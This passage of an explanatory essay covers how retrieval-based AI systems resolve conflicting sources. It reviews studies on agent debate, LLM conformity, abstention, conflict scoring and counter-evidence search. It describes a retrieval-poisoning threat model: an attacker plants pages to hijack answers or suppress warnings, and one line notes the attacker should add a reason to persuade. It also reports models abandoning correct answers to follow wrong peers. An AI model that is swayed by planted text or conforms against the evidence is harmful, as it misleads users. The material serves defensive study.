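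Those averages don't show how rarely agents in a wrong majority switched to the right answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began in a wrong majority, it ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with only 3.6% for the weaker Flash-Lite agents. The agent outside the majority was not always right, so these figures somewhat understate how persuasive a correct dissenter was. Agents that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. He and colleagues also cite research in which debate was no more accurate than combining independent answers by the same rule.

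### Agents that follow the group

The most thorough evidence on conformity comes from Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them what other models had supposedly answered. The questions included exam questions (MMLU), difficult science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). The table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned for the peers' wrong answer.

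| What the peers claimed | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All wrong, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models conformed most when they could not check the answer. On SimpleQA, they gave up 74.4% of their correct answers when the answer was a date and 59.8% when it was a person, so a question about a brewery's founding date is close to the worst case for conformity.

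The peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason. Confident falsehoods therefore seem more dangerous to a voting rule that counts confidence than to a model that reads the claim. The agency would do best to invent a reason, as its page already does.

A single correct dissenter partly protected other models, cutting the rate on SimpleQA from 71.0% to 54.9%. A dissenter with a different wrong answer had almost no effect, so the benefit came from what the dissenter said rather than from breaking the unanimity.

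Hussain and Nielbo also tested instructions meant to make models more independent, and found the same trade-off between hijacks and missed corrections. With the strongest published instruction, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers when their peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when the peers were right and the models were wrong. Four other instructions, including one the researchers wrote to avoid the problem, produced similar trade-offs.

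Asking the model to reason before answering helped on subjects such as mathematics, where it can work out the answer. On those subjects, the model kept 7.2 points more correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Neither figure changed much on subjects that depend on recall.

These peers were scripted, and the models had no documents. An agent in MADAM-RAG receives its document in every round, which should make it harder to sway. But the formula supplies only the aggregator's summary alongside the document, not the agent's own previous response, and that omission may make it easier to sway. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave up a correct answer to join a majority, and found that their internal activity still represented a fact the original answer had depended on. Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it raised the rate at which one small model gave in from 8% to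 89%. An agent in MADAM-RAG could therefore side with the aggregator without finding anything wrong with its document, and the debate would stop because everyone appeared to agree.

### Equal time for both sides

A judged debate can give each date one advocate, no matter how many pages support it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, even if they already held strong beliefs.

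In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

In the brewery example, this format would stop nine copies of a misprint from winning through repetition. It would also help the agency, whose single page would get half the debate. Equal time therefore makes both corrections and hijacks more likely, unless the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

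Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. MADAM-RAG's agents are all copies of one model, which is the less favourable arrangement for a lone correct agent. Wang and colleagues did not test a mixed group.

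## Reporting a conflict that the evidence does not settle

MADAM-RAG's aggregator writes an answer after the last round even if the agents still disagree, but sometimes neither answer deserves much confidence. If nine independent pages are each right 60% of the time and the dissenter is right 98% of the time, the dissenter's answer, 1847, has a 56% probability of being correct. A system that answers 1847 without mentioning the conflict will be wrong in 44% of such cases, and the reader won't know that the evidence was nearly balanced.

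An operator can choose a different response for such cases:

- Give the majority answer with a probability. A lone planted page then can't change the answer, though it may lower the stated probability. A correct lone page still loses, but a low probability warns the reader to check.
- Report both dates with their sources. Neither date wins, so the system itself commits neither error, but the reader has to choose, and a planted date reaches everyone who asks.
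- Search further. Only this choice adds evidence, so it can reduce hijacks and missed corrections together, unless the attacker also supplies what the search finds.
- Decline to answer. This prevents both errors, but it also withholds right answers.

### What declining costs

In the two versions of the brewery story, the probabilities of a hijack and a missed correction add up to one. If the system declines with probability a, they add up to 1 − a, and so do the probabilities of a right answer in the two versions. Declining therefore removes as many right answers as wrong ones. Declining makes sense only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, or if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

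Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. An answer with probability q then has an expected score of 2q − 1, so the system should answer if q is above one half. When one of two dates must be right, the likelier one nearly always passes that test. If a wrong answer instead costs c times as much as a right one gains, the system should answer only when

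q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the system would decline to answer at 56%. If a 95% accurate historian contradicted nine copies of one gazetteer, the probability of 1847 would be 93%, and the system would answer 1847.

The size of a disagreement can't replace this calculation. Pham Van and Tran prove that a measure of disagreement doesn't help to choose between two sources if it tends to take the same values whichever is right. They tested AdaCAD, a method that gives retrieved text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the text was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly on its own and 0.367 if it couldn't. In 267 cases where the text was wrong but the model could answer correctly on its own, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for ordinary reading.

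The researchers' own system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is, partly from how consistently the model repeats a fact over six runs. It then states what each source supports, and either commits to an answer or declines. In the same 267 cases, it was right 32.2% and wrong 16.5% of the time. It also needs an estimate of how often retrieved text is right, and its best results came when the researchers supplied the true figure. An operator would have trouble supplying that estimate without a good figure for how often lone pages are right.

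Telling a model to decline when the evidence is insufficient doesn't stop a planted passage from hijacking its answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models this instruction. They answered at most 3% of questions when the passages contained no answer, but 41.6% when one of five passages supported a false answer and the other four contained none. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name. The models checked whether the passages contained an answer, and a planted passage always contains one. Adding a check against the model's memory cut the rate to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers.

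### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

Many factuality measures count a claim as supported if any retrieved document backs it, even if other documents contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that keeps the documents apart:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
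3. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims in conflict.
4. For each claim, the method also divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict it. ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) is the average of these ratios.

Lower scores are better. Applied to the ten brewery pages, the method would give these results for answers that consist of a single claim:

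| Claim | Support | Contradict | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brewery opened in 1874. | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The brewery opened in 1847. | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Most pages give 1874, but one gives 1847 and cites a licence. | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer that reports both dates scores best. Of the two answers that give only one date, CS-R gives the majority's the better score, even in the version of the story where the majority is wrong. The scores therefore measure whether an answer reflects the documents, not whether it is true.

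In the labelling step, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 90.1% of the conflicts and 97.7% of the cases without one across 2,293 test items. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the test data.

They then had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 controversial topics from documents that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention conflict, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements. Each cell gives CS-C, then CS-R:

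| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% / 0.146 | 50.4% / 0.142 | 50.2% / 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% / 0.152 | 51.0% / 0.145 | 51.2% / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% / 0.171 | 52.0% / 0.164 | 55.8% / 0.185 |

With every prompt, about half the claims were in conflict. The low CS-R values imply that, on average, at most about a third of the relevant documents contradicted each of these claims, so the models mostly stated what the majority of those documents supported.

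But the scores may be unfair to careful reports. Suppose a model writes, "Nine pages give 1874. One gives 1847." If the first step reduces this to two claims about the opening date, both claims are in conflict, even though the report is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this may explain why the detailed rules didn't reliably help.

### Using the score to revise answers

Liu and colleagues also told models about detected conflicts and asked them to answer again. They used a version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with two options per question and ten documents from Google. For comparison, they also prompted models to use the evidence carefully without giving them conflict feedback. The last two columns cover only questions where the method found a conflict.

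| Model | Ordinary RAG | Careful prompt | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.2% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 64.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 48.8% | 1.6% |

Feedback helped every model, but it beat the careful prompt by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from simply having a second attempt. The models did revise selectively, since the share of wrong answers they corrected was much larger than the share of right answers they changed to wrong ones.

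A model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After feedback from ConflictScore, it switched to the wrong answer because several documents described chewing itself as illegal. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so the feedback didn't indicate which ones to trust. For the same reason, a single planted page is enough to make it label a sound claim as conflicting.

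### Searching for evidence against an agreed answer

ConflictScore finds only conflicts among documents that the system already has. If all ten results repeat the gazetteer's misprint, it finds nothing. *Unanimously Wrong*, the study of medical exam questions in which counter-evidence overturned a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, uses a method called ProbeGuard to look for the missing evidence. When a model gives the same answer eight times, the method works as follows:

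1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times with these documents in its context. The prompt tells it to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
3. Software computes the keep rate, which is the share of the new answers that match the original one.
4. A classifier checks how far the reasons given for the original eight answers support one another. Software combines this score with the keep rate.
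5. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system gives its original answer. Otherwise it withholds the answer, so that a clinician can decide.

In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital. All eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. The model then ran its own counter-queries about hospital-acquired pneumonia, and after reading the results it switched to the correct bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, all eight times. In the brewery example, a model that searched for evidence against 1874 in the same way might find the archive's catalogue.

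However, the method often fails to detect a wrong answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, most of Qwen3-8B's wrong unanimous answers survived the counter-evidence. The combined score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What the guarantee covers

The threshold guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that the error rate among the questions the system answers is no higher than a limit α that the operator chooses.

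To set the threshold, the operator needs calibration questions with known answers. Software tries 20 thresholds, which would let the system answer between 5% and 100% of them. For each threshold it counts the n answers above it and the E errors among them, then computes

P = Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ E]

P is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. The software accepts a threshold only if P is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. It divides by 40 because it tests 20 thresholds in each of two groups: questions with unanimous first answers and questions on which agreement came later. It then uses the accepted threshold that lets the system answer the most questions. With α at 15%, accepting a threshold requires at least 42 calibration answers, even if all of them are correct, since 0.85⁴² is about 0.0011.

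These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the 746 MedQA questions with unanimous first answers:

| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 86.6% |
| Error limit of 15% | 55.3% | 91.0% |
| Error limit of 10%, with more calibration questions | 21.9% | 93.5% |

With the additional calibration questions, the system could answer 89.2% of questions under the 15% error limit. Its error rate when answering every question was 13.4%, already below the limit, so the smaller calibration set was mainly too small to show this. Over all 746 questions, the rule in the second row would withhold about 63 wrong answers and 270 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

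The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. When the researchers combined two medical question sets that had different error rates, the method could not certify anything. The limit applies to the average across a group, so a subgroup can exceed it. In emergency medicine, the error rate among answered questions was 19.1%, above the 15% limit.

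An attacker breaks the assumption by changing the evidence after calibration. For example, the agency could plant pages for the counter-search to find. Because ProbeGuard withholds an answer instead of replacing it, those pages could stop the system from answering 1874 but couldn't make it answer 1847. That helps the brewery, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who only wants to suppress a safety warning.

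### False balance

If a system always reports dissent, a lone source can get its claim in front of readers without showing that it is right. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one side. It cites 2020 research in which false statements swayed people even when they appeared alongside a fact-check. If one in ten lone sources is right, a system that reports them all will repeat nine false claims for every correct one.

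Repeating a claim can also strengthen it in later searches, as Germain suspected of the BBC's article about the invented hot-dog championship.

A fixed quota of documents for each side can correct one-sided evidence, but it can also create false balance. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, planted accurate but one-sided documents on 210 controversial questions. Their defence gives the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and tells it to avoid bias. This cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average slant from +0.37 to +0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. The quota suits questions on which both sides have a case, as the researchers intended. In the brewery case, it would discard seven of the nine pages for 1874 and keep the only page for 1847.

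The case for reporting dissent is that readers can't catch an error if the system leaves out the source that disagrees. A reader may know the historian or be able to phone the archive. The system's probabilities also depend on guesses about how accurate the sources are and whether they copied one another, and if those guesses are wrong, every user gets the same wrong date.

The objection is a good reason not to give both dates equal prominence, but a much weaker reason not to mention a dissenter along with the strength of its evidence. "Nine pages against one" isn't a fair measure of that strength if the nine are copies, so a report should describe the original sources behind the pages where the system can identify them.

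Cattan and colleagues recommend that, depending on the type of conflict, a model should summarise conflicting opinions neutrally, prefer current information to outdated information, or disregard misinformation. With an ordinary prompt, models followed these recommendations in 59% to 68% of cases. Telling them the type of conflict raised that rate by 24 percentage points on average, but the best model identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time. Some models also hedged when the sources didn't conflict. The rule for misinformation gives little help in the brewery case, because the system would first have to identify which date is false.

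### How readers use conflicting sources

Sources help readers reject wrong answers, though most readers don't open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional AI system. When an answer came without an explanation, adding links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. But 189 participants never clicked a link, so many readers will miss a dissenting view if the answer only links to it.

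People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). Only three of the questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw an AI summary that conflicted with user reviews were less likely to consider the information sufficient. That reaction is useful if they go on to check, but it could also make them doubt a sound answer.

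Readers want to know who is behind a claim. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker that gave them two documents per claim. Some also got an explanation of how agreement or conflict between the documents affected the AI's certainty. Participants found the documents most useful, whether or not they got an explanation. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

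Readers may still prefer a simpler report to a careful one. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. None of these studies tested one source against nine. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found contradictory advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, but it leaves the effects of conflicting AI answers on users to future research.

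### Three answers about the brewery

Suppose the dissenter is weak. The nine pages rely on separate records, the tenth is on a three-week-old website, and the archive's complete catalogue lists no such licence. The system could answer:

> The brewery opened in 1874, according to nine websites that used separate records.

The list of sources can include the tenth page with the label "gives 1847; the archive's catalogue lists no such licence". This keeps the agency's date out of the main answer but lets readers find it. If the question were about a drug dose, the dissent would belong in the main answer, because even a small chance of a missed correction could matter.

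If the dissenter is strong, the answer should also explain why so many pages are wrong. Suppose the historian has a checked record of 95% accuracy and all nine websites copied the gazetteer:

> The brewery most likely opened in 1847. A local historian cites the original licence in the county archive. Many websites give 1874, but they copied that date from a single gazetteer.

A reader who later comes across 1874 elsewhere will then know why. If the archive confirms the licence, the system can drop "most likely".

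When the dissenter's standing is unknown, a single probability would be misleading. The chance that 1847 is right could be about 4% if the tenth page is no better than nine independent ones, or 93% if it is the historian's and the others are copies. The system should search for the licence first. If it finds nothing either way, it could answer:

> Sources disagree about whether the brewery opened in 1847 or 1874. Nine websites give 1874, but they may have copied it from one another. One page gives 1847 and cites a licence in the county archive. Nobody has confirmed that the licence exists, but the archive should be able to check.

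If the agency published the tenth page, this answer gives that page's date some publicity, but it also directs the reader to where they can find out that the licence doesn't exist.
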